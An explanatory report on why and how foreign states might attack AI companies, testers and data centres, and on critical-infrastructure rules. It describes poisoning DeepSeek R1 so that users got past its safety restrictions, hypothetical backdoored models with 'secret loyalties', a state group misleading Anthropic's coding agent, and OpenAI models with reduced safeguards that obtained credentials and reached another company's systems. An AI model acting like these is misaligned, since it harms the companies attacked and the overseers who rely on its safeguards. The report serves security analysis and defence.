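# State-sponsored attacks on companies that build or test AI, the weakness of their defences, and the reach of critical infrastructure rules

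## What AI companies hold, and what critical infrastructure protection is

Companies that build or test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold models, the know-how behind them and a good deal of other people's data, all of which a foreign government might want to copy, read or damage. A few private firms train the most capable general-purpose models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Smaller organisations test those models or supply training data, and other companies own the buildings and the machines that run the models.

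Most companies plan their security around criminals, competitors and careless staff. The American research organisation RAND (2024) observed in a study of how to protect AI models that discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by nation states. It argued that AI companies have to consider such operations because their models may come to matter for national security. A private company may therefore have to withstand an intelligence service, which few private firms expected to do alone. The central questions are how far it can do so and what a government should do when it can't.

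### The companies and their assets

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains models at or near the current limit of capability. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the model's output, and the final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

RAND concentrated on weights because they hold the result of a developer's spending on training. It compared reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into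 which the numbers fit, but RAND thought that someone with the weights might be able to infer it. A stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. RAND judged in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them off its network. But customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the company can't simply keep the weights offline.

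Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge used to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at the same time. Some can also be explained very briefly. Experts at the study's workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

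Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but that model becomes outdated. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this method before publication would have gained no model, but would have had an advantage in each one it later built.

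A developer also holds unreleased models, internal test results, and whatever customers type into its products or upload to them. Some of that customer material is presumably official. *AI Integrity*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the share of US federal employees who use AI daily at over 60%. The developer holds credentials too, the passwords and digital keys that give access to everything else.

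AI testers, or third-party evaluators, are organisations separate from the developer that examine a model's capabilities, safety or security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among them, and governments have set up institutes that do similar work. What a tester holds depends on how much access the developer gives it. With black-box access, it can only put questions to the model and read the answers. With white-box access, it can inspect the weights, the internal workings and the training data. Grey-box access is in between. For example, a tester may be allowed to retrain the model on the tester's own examples but not to inspect all of it. Deeper access allows better tests, but it also makes a theft from the tester more damaging.

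METR (2026) has published its own inventory, which sorts company data into four grades, here from least to most sensitive:

- material that METR publishes anyway
- unpublished results on public models, and the keys that give access to those models
- outputs of private models and hidden reasoning (the working that a developer does not show to users), with keys to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards
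- confidential business information, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents

The third grade matters because, to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester may need a version that doesn't refuse to try. A small non-profit can therefore have access to a version that the developer would never sell.

Training-data suppliers are contractors that collect, write or grade the examples from which a model learns. Their files can reveal how a developer shapes its models. Hurel and colleagues write that one of Anthropic's contractors left a folder publicly accessible. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's behaviour. The journalists who reported the lapse found no evidence of malicious use.

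The last group is cloud and data-centre operators. The BBC's *Data centres as vital as NHS and power grid, government says* describes data centres as huge warehouses full of computers that remotely power services such as AI applications. The operators hold the machines that store a model's weights while it runs, as well as the records of banks, hospitals and millions of private people. The categories overlap, since Google, for example, both trains frontier models and rents out computing power.

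### Theft, spying and sabotage

Security specialists divide their task into confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems) and availability (keeping the service running). A hostile state can attack any of these, and how it does so depends on its purpose.

Theft means taking a copy of something valuable. For example, an intruder might reach the server that stores a model's weights and send the file to a machine abroad, after which they have no need to come back. Theft does not always require a break-in. Hurel and colleagues count distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a kind of model theft. Distillation copies part of a model's ability through the same interface that paying customers use.

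Spying also breaches confidentiality, but the spy wants to keep their access. An intelligence service that reads a developer's internal email for two years could learn when the next model will be released, which experiments failed and which engineers are unhappy, and it may never take a file large enough for anyone to notice.

Sabotage covers both altering a model and taking a service down. IAPS divides alteration into making a model worse at its work and planting hidden behaviour in it. One such behaviour is a backdoor, in which a trigger phrase switches on a harmful response while the model otherwise behaves normally. IAPS gives the real example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed malicious text in public code repositories from which the model DeepSeek R1 learned. He did this alone and without breaking into any system. According to IAPS, users could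 afterwards get past the model's safety restrictions. This effect was modest and fell far short of the "secret loyalties" in the paper's title, where a model would scheme for a hidden master without any trigger. IAPS judged that existing models lacked the awareness and agency for that, but expected that later ones might have them.

The crudest form of sabotage is taking a service down, for instance by disabling the data centre that runs a model. Companies already have the most reason to guard against this form, since customers complain within minutes. A copied file or a well-made backdoor produces no complaints, which is one reason to doubt that market pressure alone will bring enough protection against either.

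### Some terms for attackers and their methods

A state-sponsored actor is a group that works for a government or under its direction. A criminal gang does not qualify if a government merely knows about or tolerates its hacking. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats for every kind of deliberate attack in their survey. They based the list on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and acknowledge that some of the threats remain hypothetical, so it is better evidence of what specialists fear than of what states have done.

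Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. It is often the weakest part of the evidence, because a thief who wants to resell access to a frontier model and a spy who wants to study it may try to break in the same way. When attackers probed METR's systems in May 2026, a tip described them as apparently after money and possibly after frontier models. Such a tip is useful to a defender, but it is far from enough to identify the attackers.

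A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. Even a company that installs every update on the day it appears can only limit how far the intruder gets.

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, for their own benefit or for others. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and trade-secret theft, alleging that he took information about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. An engineer who accidentally reveals a training technique in conversation also exposes a secret, but is not an insider in this sense.

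A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software, hardware or a contractor that the target relies on. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen digital keys belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records. The attackers used the keys to take large volumes of data from companies without needing their passwords.

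RAND grades attackers by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states, and grades defences to match.

### Critical infrastructure and designation

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, and which the law therefore treats specially. Electricity and water are standard examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea to American and British military theorists between the world wars, who hoped that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war with relatively little effort. In the Second World War, Allied planners struggled to identify which targets were critical, and the enemy economy often coped with the loss of those they hit. In the 1990s, the United States applied the same thinking to its own vulnerabilities.

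Governments have reason to concern themselves with the defences of private companies, because private firms own much of the critical infrastructure and, left to themselves, will probably spend too little on protecting it. A firm normally spends on security in proportion to what it stands to lose itself, but when a power company fails, most of the loss falls on other people.

The definition of critical infrastructure that the US Congress adopted in 2001 covers systems and assets so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. That wording fits the bombing of a power station well but the theft of model weights rather badly, since the original model keeps running. British officials use a broader definition. *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*, a commentary by the law firm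 Slaughter and May, quotes the security authority's definition, which includes "loss or compromise" and under which a significant impact on national security is enough. A stolen model could more easily fall under that definition.

Designation is the official act of naming a sector, company or supplier as critical. The United States recognises 16 critical sectors, each with a federal agency responsible for it. Britain had 13 in September 2024, when the government designated data centres as critical too.

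It is hard to decide what counts as critical infrastructure. An American database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then it included petting zoos and water parks. If the label covers everything, it doesn't help in deciding what to protect first. Partly for this reason, policy has moved some way from guarding listed assets towards keeping essential functions going when an asset fails. For AI, the older approach would mean deciding which data centres need stronger protection, and the newer one would mean checking whether a hospital that relies on a model can carry on without it.

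Designation usually brings security duties and a duty to report incidents. The European Union's *EU Directive on Cybersecurity* (2024), for example, sets risk-management measures for the types of organisation it covers and requires them to report incidents. These reports let the authorities warn others and see patterns that no single victim could. Australia sets reporting deadlines in hours, and Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity Australia*, another law firm's summary, adds that the government may intervene in an incident and compel a company to act.

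The third consequence is help. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* promised data-centre operators a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordinated emergency services if something went wrong. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers free security services, and sector bodies share threat intelligence. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported in November that CISA had picked out about 100 vital companies to approach first. Much of the American system is voluntary, however, and it has become less settled. In 2025 the Trump administration abolished the legal framework that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence, and in early 2026 a replacement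 was still under consideration.

This third consequence may matter most for an AI company facing a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the strongest protection for algorithmic insights would require measures such as government-standard staff vetting and sealed facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, and that companies might be unable to achieve some of these without a government's help.

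## Why a state would target an AI company: the strategic argument

A government that breaks into an AI company takes up the time of scarce specialists, perhaps uses up a zero-day, and risks a dispute if the victim finds out who did it. The case for expecting attacks therefore depends on what an AI company has that is worth the trouble.

The political scientist Arnold (2025) makes the most ambitious argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He argues that if China built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before the United States, it could gain a monopoly on global power, and that it might get there first through espionage or sabotage. If he is right, ordinary consequences would not deter an attack. But a state that steals a copy of a model leaves the original in place, so at best it draws level until the victim's next model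 appears. To get ahead, it would also have to slow the victim down or improve the copy faster than the victim improves the original.

Arnold's conclusion also depends on a short lead in AI becoming a lasting one, and nobody has shown that it would. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point to a memo leaked from Google in 2023, whose writer thought AI companies had "no moat", meaning that nothing stopped one from overtaking another. The more modest motives for an attack would apply whether or not a lead lasts.

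### Saving the cost and time of training

Stealing a frontier model is worthwhile if the model is expensive to train, a copy is cheap to run, and the thief could not build anything as good in the same time. The first condition is hardly in doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a leading model built two years after the $200 million Gemini Ultra would cost between $800 million and about $2.5 billion.

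For a large state, money probably matters less than time and chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to limit what Chinese companies can train. Stealing a model's weights avoids the training run, which ties up a very large number of those chips for months. Because the controls make the chips scarcer, they also make stolen weights more valuable.

However, the thief still needs chips to run the model, and the controls make those scarce too. Which effect matters more depends on how the thief plans to use the model. RAND estimated a running cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would buy 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Even if a current model cost twenty times as much to run, the same money would buy 7.5 billion words, which is plenty for an intelligence service with a few hundred analysts but little for a public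 service with hundreds of millions of users. Chip controls therefore probably strengthen a spy agency's motive to steal a model, but may weaken the motive of a government that hopes to launch a rival product.

Countries other than China also have this motive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that develops and runs frontier systems, and almost no other state can train models at the leaders' pace. In June 2026, those other states learned that they could lose access to American models. The US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning.

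No such order could switch off a stolen copy, so an ally that fears being cut off has some of the same reasons to want one as a rival does. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models (whose weights anyone may download) and shared regional computing. They don't suggest that allies would steal a copy.

### Running a model without its safeguards

A state that wants help with hacking or weapons research would prefer a copy of an AI model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. That is a reason to steal the model only if the state can't get what it wants through an ordinary account.

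States have so far found ordinary accounts quite useful. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the operators told Anthropic's coding agent that they were doing defensive security testing, then gave it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them, without needing to steal the model. This was not an isolated case of a state using commercial AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in their cyber operations.

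But Anthropic noticed the campaign and disclosed it. If the group had run a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect. For abilities that a developer sells to everyone, a thief therefore gains mainly secrecy and the assurance that nobody will cut off access halfway through an operation.

A thief gains more from a model whose safeguards actually hold back an ability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident with several of its most capable models, which it was running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, and they reject the claim that the models had "gone rogue". If they are right, the incident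 is a fair guide to what a thief could do on purpose, because a thief would also remove the safeguards and would choose the target.

### Hacking tools and secret discoveries

Some models are valuable to a state as weapons, regardless of their commercial value. The best-known example is Mythos. Anthropic has tightly limited access to the model because of fears about its hacking ability. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's own.

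Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and a US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a joint testing exercise. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official, who spoke anonymously, said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Breaking in takes much more than finding a flaw, and the testers presumably started with access to classified systems that a foreign attacker would first have to gain. Even so, a tool that finds flaws in such systems within hours would interest any intelligence service.

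Other specialists doubted that Mythos was exceptional. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration asking it to lift the June restrictions. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Their request gave them a reason to play down Mythos's advantage, but as Finley notes, many of them said they regularly used other companies' models and open-source ones for security work. If they were right, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos in particular.

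A test from the following month suggests that they were too dismissive, at least about open models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One benchmark used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was to run code of the attacker's choice. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. They warn that this is a single benchmark, and that ordinary customers would not see such results because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. But someone who stole a closed model might see them, because they would run it in much the same condition.

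The agencies expect such models to become more valuable. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand predicted in June that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. By December, the NSA had something more definite to report.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls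 for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms at risk. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than anything the NSA or any company has confirmed.

Three days later, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported without naming his sources that the companies had not cracked encryption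 but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

According to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A state with such an archive could use a new decryption method on messages it recorded years ago, and the method might fit in a short document. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards by the middle of 2027, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish, but better encryption will not protect messages that adversaries have already copied.

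A state may not need to steal the discovery, which is the main reason to doubt this motive. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only research labs, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third group could too. Theft would then save a state some time, and its value would depend on how much.

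### A route to customers, and a target in a crisis

An attacker may want access to the company's customers more than its models. Some customers give models confidential material and let them act on their computer systems, so breaking into one provider could expose thousands of organisations. The theft of Drift's keys in 2025 worked this way, although Drift supplied chatbots and was not a frontier developer. The motive is weaker where customers keep their most sensitive work away from outside providers, or run the model on machines the developer cannot reach.

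Sabotage is harder to justify in peacetime. It gives the attacker little lasting benefit, ends any secret access it had, and is more likely than spying to provoke a response. In a military crisis, however, a few days of disruption might help the attacker a great deal. A state that thinks this way has reason to break in early and wait until it needs to act. Sabotage could also slow a rival's research by spoiling a long training run, which would help an attacker that was behind even if it never obtained a model.

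The attack might not cost much. Arnold cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse data centres for less than $20,000. He does not say how long the paralysis would last or how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Both matter because a large provider can presumably move some work to other sites.

Whether the damage would spread depends on how much customers rely on a single model. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 unintentionally tested this, and customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. But the order covered only two models, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry about dependence more than most, still call the danger to national defences prospective rather than immediate. The motive for sabotage will probably grow as hospitals, banks and armed forces hand more of their work to a few models.

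### What testers know early

AI testers have far less to steal than developers, but they may have access to a model weeks before its release, and their files may describe how its safeguards fail. A state that read those files would know how to misuse the model before the developer had fixed them. It would also learn what its rivals would soon be able to do.

The cryptographic discoveries show how valuable test results can be. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing models before release, so for a time the test records were perhaps more sensitive than any product either company sold. Governments are also starting to test models. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can volunteer their most advanced systems for up to a month of federal vetting before release, which creates another place where an outsider might find the unreleased systems.

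However, many testers have only black-box access. A thief with a tester's keys could use the model only until someone noticed and the developer cancelled them, so a state would gain less than it could by breaking into the developer. It would therefore have reason to target a tester only if the tester were much easier to break into. That is plausible for a small non-profit but needs evidence.

### When an attack pays: an illustrative calculation

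Suppose an operation costs C and the prize is worth V. If the chance of success is p, the attacker can expect to gain p × V before costs, so the operation is worthwhile when p is greater than C/V. For a $10 million operation and a $1 billion prize, the break-even chance is 1%, so a company that stopped 98 of every 100 such attempts would still be worth attacking.

All of these numbers are invented, and the first version of the sum leaves out a good deal. A stolen model loses its value as better ones appear. The thief has to pay for computing power to run it, which we can call R. There is also some chance, q, that the victim's government identifies the attacker and retaliates at a cost of L, whether or not the theft succeeded. The operation then pays only if:

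p > (C + q × L) / (V − R)

In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows before it.

| Assumption | Gain if the theft succeeds | Cost in any case | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays useful for 24 months | $1,000 million | $10 million | 1% |
| It stays useful for only 6 months | $250 million | $10 million | 4% |
| Running it costs $50 million | $200 million | $10 million | 5% |
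| There is a 20% chance of retaliation costing $300 million | $200 million | $70 million | 35% |

A short useful life and the cost of running the model raise the threshold only to 5%. Retaliation raises it much more. If retaliation would cost the attacker $1 billion instead of $300 million, the expected cost would be $210 million and the theft would not pay even if it were certain to succeed. But if the chance of retaliation were only 1%, as it might be for an attacker that hides well, the threshold in the last row would drop from 35% to 6.5%. Attribution therefore matters for deterrence as well as for the historical record.

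The result is just as sensitive to V, which nobody knows. A state that believed Arnold's argument might value the same model at $10 billion over 24 months, and its threshold would be about 3% even with the 20% risk of retaliation. Governments don't put dollar values on such things, and they may fear a public failure more than the formula implies. C should also include whatever else the same team and zero-day could have achieved, perhaps against a defence ministry. Still, the formula helps to separate what a company can change, which is the difficulty and expense of an attack, from the threat of retaliation, which only governments can make credible.

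### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

V should only count what the thief gains over the next best option. States have several options, the most obvious being to download an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, and the gap is narrowing. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. If a free model gave a state three quarters of what it wanted from a theft worth $1 billion, V would be $250 million. For hacking, the free model may provide much less than that, because the last few steps decide whether an attack works.

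A state could also wait instead of stealing a model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months before. Anyone who had stolen the older model would by then have had a poor tool. This is a good argument against a single expensive theft, but it is less convincing against theft in general, because a few months with the best hacking model may be long enough to break into systems where the intruder can then stay for years.

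Distillation may be cheaper still, since it needs accounts rather than a break-in. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a good substitute for stealing a commercial product, but it produces only a partial copy and can't reach a model that the developer has not made available, so it is a bad substitute for stealing Mythos or a secret cryptographic method.

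An intelligence service might also prefer to keep quiet access to a developer's systems rather than steal a copy of a model's weights. Stolen weights go out of date, while a spy who reads the developer's internal messages keeps learning about each new model and method. This weakens the case for expecting weight theft, but the company has an intruder in either case.

This reasoning cannot show that any state has acted on these motives. Arnold writes that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI labs. He bases this on China's record of stealing intellectual property, an FBI director's remark that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, and an indictment over AI secrets at Google. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the FBI's count covers far more than AI, and an indictment is only an allegation. A state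 with strong reasons to attack may still hold back because it fears retaliation, has better targets or can get enough from an ordinary subscription. An absence of public cases would not prove restraint either, because a service that wanted lasting access would try hard to avoid exposure.

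## What resources state attackers can bring: expert judgement and past operations

Whether an AI company can keep out a foreign intelligence service depends partly on the resources that service can commit to one operation. Intelligence services don't publish this, so the public evidence comes mostly from specialists in attack and defence, and from operations against other kinds of company that eventually became public.

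The vocabulary for comparing attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The study sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind them.

### Five classes of attacker

Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it, so an intelligence agency may run a routine OC4 operation against one company and reserve its OC5 operations for another. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

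| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Methods at least 60% likely to work (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 13 |
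| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 29 |

The last column shows how many methods the study's experts gave one of the two highest scores, assuming the target has only basic defences.

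Insiders have far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access. Nevo and colleagues put both in OC3 because a company has to invest about as much to stop either.

An OC4 operation has advantages over an OC3 operation beyond its larger budget. It can also draw on legal cover and the state's ability to intercept communications, both of which a criminal gang would lack even if it had $10 million.

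According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the upper limits of staff and budget for OC4, 100 operations would take 10,000 people and $1 billion, which a large state can afford. The US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Leaked documents recorded 231 American operations in 2011, though many may have been much smaller than OC4.

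Far fewer states could pay for OC5 operations. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, a figure that traces back to a defector's 2015 account. That budget could fund dozens of OC4 operations, but a single $1 billion operation spread over four years would take roughly 30% to 60% of its annual spending.

The budgets also leave a lot out. OC4's $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover a specialist's pay in a rich country. The tools, servers and access gained in earlier operations must come from somewhere else. Nevo and colleagues make a similar point about estimates of attack costs. Someone starting from nothing might pay $500,000 for a way to take over a Chrome browser, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. A company that estimates the cost of breaking in from scratch will therefore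 overestimate how much a state needs to spend, and how valuable the company's secrets must be to justify an attack.

### What the experts scored

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Fifteen are conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and finding badly protected copies of a file. Five are specific to AI, including exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to copy a model through its answers. Three go through suppliers, and three collect data by unusual means, such as wiretaps or the faint signals that computers give off. Seven need physical access, from planting a small device to a military takeover. The last five work through people, for example by bribery or getting an agent hired.

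The list covers only theft of weights, so it leaves out methods mainly useful for sabotage, such as poisoning a model's training data.

A vector could get onto the list in three ways. Most had worked in a real attack on some digital system. Others, including several of the AI-specific ones, had not, but most of the experts who commented thought they soon would. A few were included because several experts said real cases existed but were not public.

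The study drew on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national-security personnel, six were prominent industry security specialists, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The interviewees therefore knew the targets well, but perhaps only a minority had first-hand experience of state operations.

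The experts scored each vector for each attacker class from 1 to 5, over several rounds and in workshops. A score of 1 meant up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point added 20 percentage points. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and Nevo and colleagues encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. Nevo and colleagues describe the final scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. They overruled anyone who called a method infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

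"Success" in these numbers means that the method gets the attacker a useful step closer to a theft, which usually takes several steps. A theft that needed four steps, each with a 70% chance, would succeed only 24% of the time. But a state can try again, and five independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of at least one theft. Real attempts are not independent, because a company that catches the first intruder will look harder for the second.

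The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with widely available protections. Against such a company, 13 methods are already likely to work for a criminal syndicate, and a routine state operation adds only five more. A state's greater capability matters little when a company is weakly defended, because criminals can already steal its weights.

### Methods that only states are likely to use

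The study's summary lists "about a dozen" attack vectors as feasible for states but probably not for anyone else, while its main text lists eight. The published scores give nine, counting vectors that scored 1 for every non-state class and higher for OC4 or OC5. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, since the number depends on the cutoff. For instance, buying or holding zero-days in large numbers scored 2 for criminal syndicates and 4 for routine state operations, so it narrowly misses the list.

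Three of the nine are technical: hidden weaknesses built into security products, extraction of a model through its public interface, and reading the signals that leak from hardware. The other six involve people, buildings or equipment that someone has to handle: placing an agent as an employee, putting pressure on the organisation itself, evading physical access controls, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The experts therefore see a state's ability to use methods other than hacking as more distinctive than the quality of its programmers. A company that spent its whole security budget on network security would still be exposed to most of these methods.

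The experts disagreed most about these methods. They largely agreed about conventional hacking, but their opinions on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence (spying through people) varied widely. They were especially divided over signals leaking from hardware and large stocks of zero-days. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific vectors. The scores for state attackers, which matter most here, are therefore the least reliable in the study.

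Nevo and colleagues think the scores may be too low. Many of their national-security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No outsider can check this. The experts are better placed to know than anyone else and may be right, but spending their careers on state threats may also lead them to overestimate how common such attacks are.

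The scores could also be too low because they are based on a foreign service that works in secret. A company whose own government is willing to raid or pressure it would be in a weaker position.

### Secrets that people can repeat

For algorithmic insights, which people can pass on in conversation, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's five attacker classes and added six attack vectors to its catalogue, for a total of 44. The additions are mostly low-tech and include drawing information out of researchers in conversation, learning from former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening from outside a building. A more unusual one is planting training data so that a company's model later gives away the company's secrets.

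The study's 20 participants rated human intelligence and weaknesses in how a company manages its staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every attacker class, including OC1. They gave similar ratings to exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and tampering with the open-source software that most AI development depends on. These methods exploit the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. The participants thought compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for OC1 and OC2.

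This result differs from that of the 2024 study, which gave bribery, extortion and every other form of human intelligence the lowest score for OC1 and OC2. Most of the difference is probably because the studies consider the theft of different things. An amateur can't bribe a stranger into copying terabytes from a monitored server, but might well hear a researcher explain a training method at a conference. The later study also counts accidental disclosure.

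The two sets of scores also measure different things. In the 2026 study, each participant said only whether a method was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score there means that many participants answered yes, not that the method works more than 80% of the time.

The second study does not independently confirm the first, because Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley worked on both and the later study copied the first's definitions of the attacker classes word for word. Its panel was also small, with only three of the 20 participants specialising in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. Even so, the participants with conventional cyber security backgrounds, who might be expected to favour technical explanations, agreed with the rest that people were a primary risk. But some of them doubted that physical measures such as shielded rooms were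 worth the cost, while most participants from the intelligence community thought these measures essential against states.

### Four operations against other companies

Past operations offer a partial check on all this, since investigators have worked out how some of them began and how long they lasted.

The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages other organisations' networks. Intruders had entered its systems by September 2019 and hid malicious code in an update that SolarWinds began sending out in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers chose which of these customers to exploit, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. The US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

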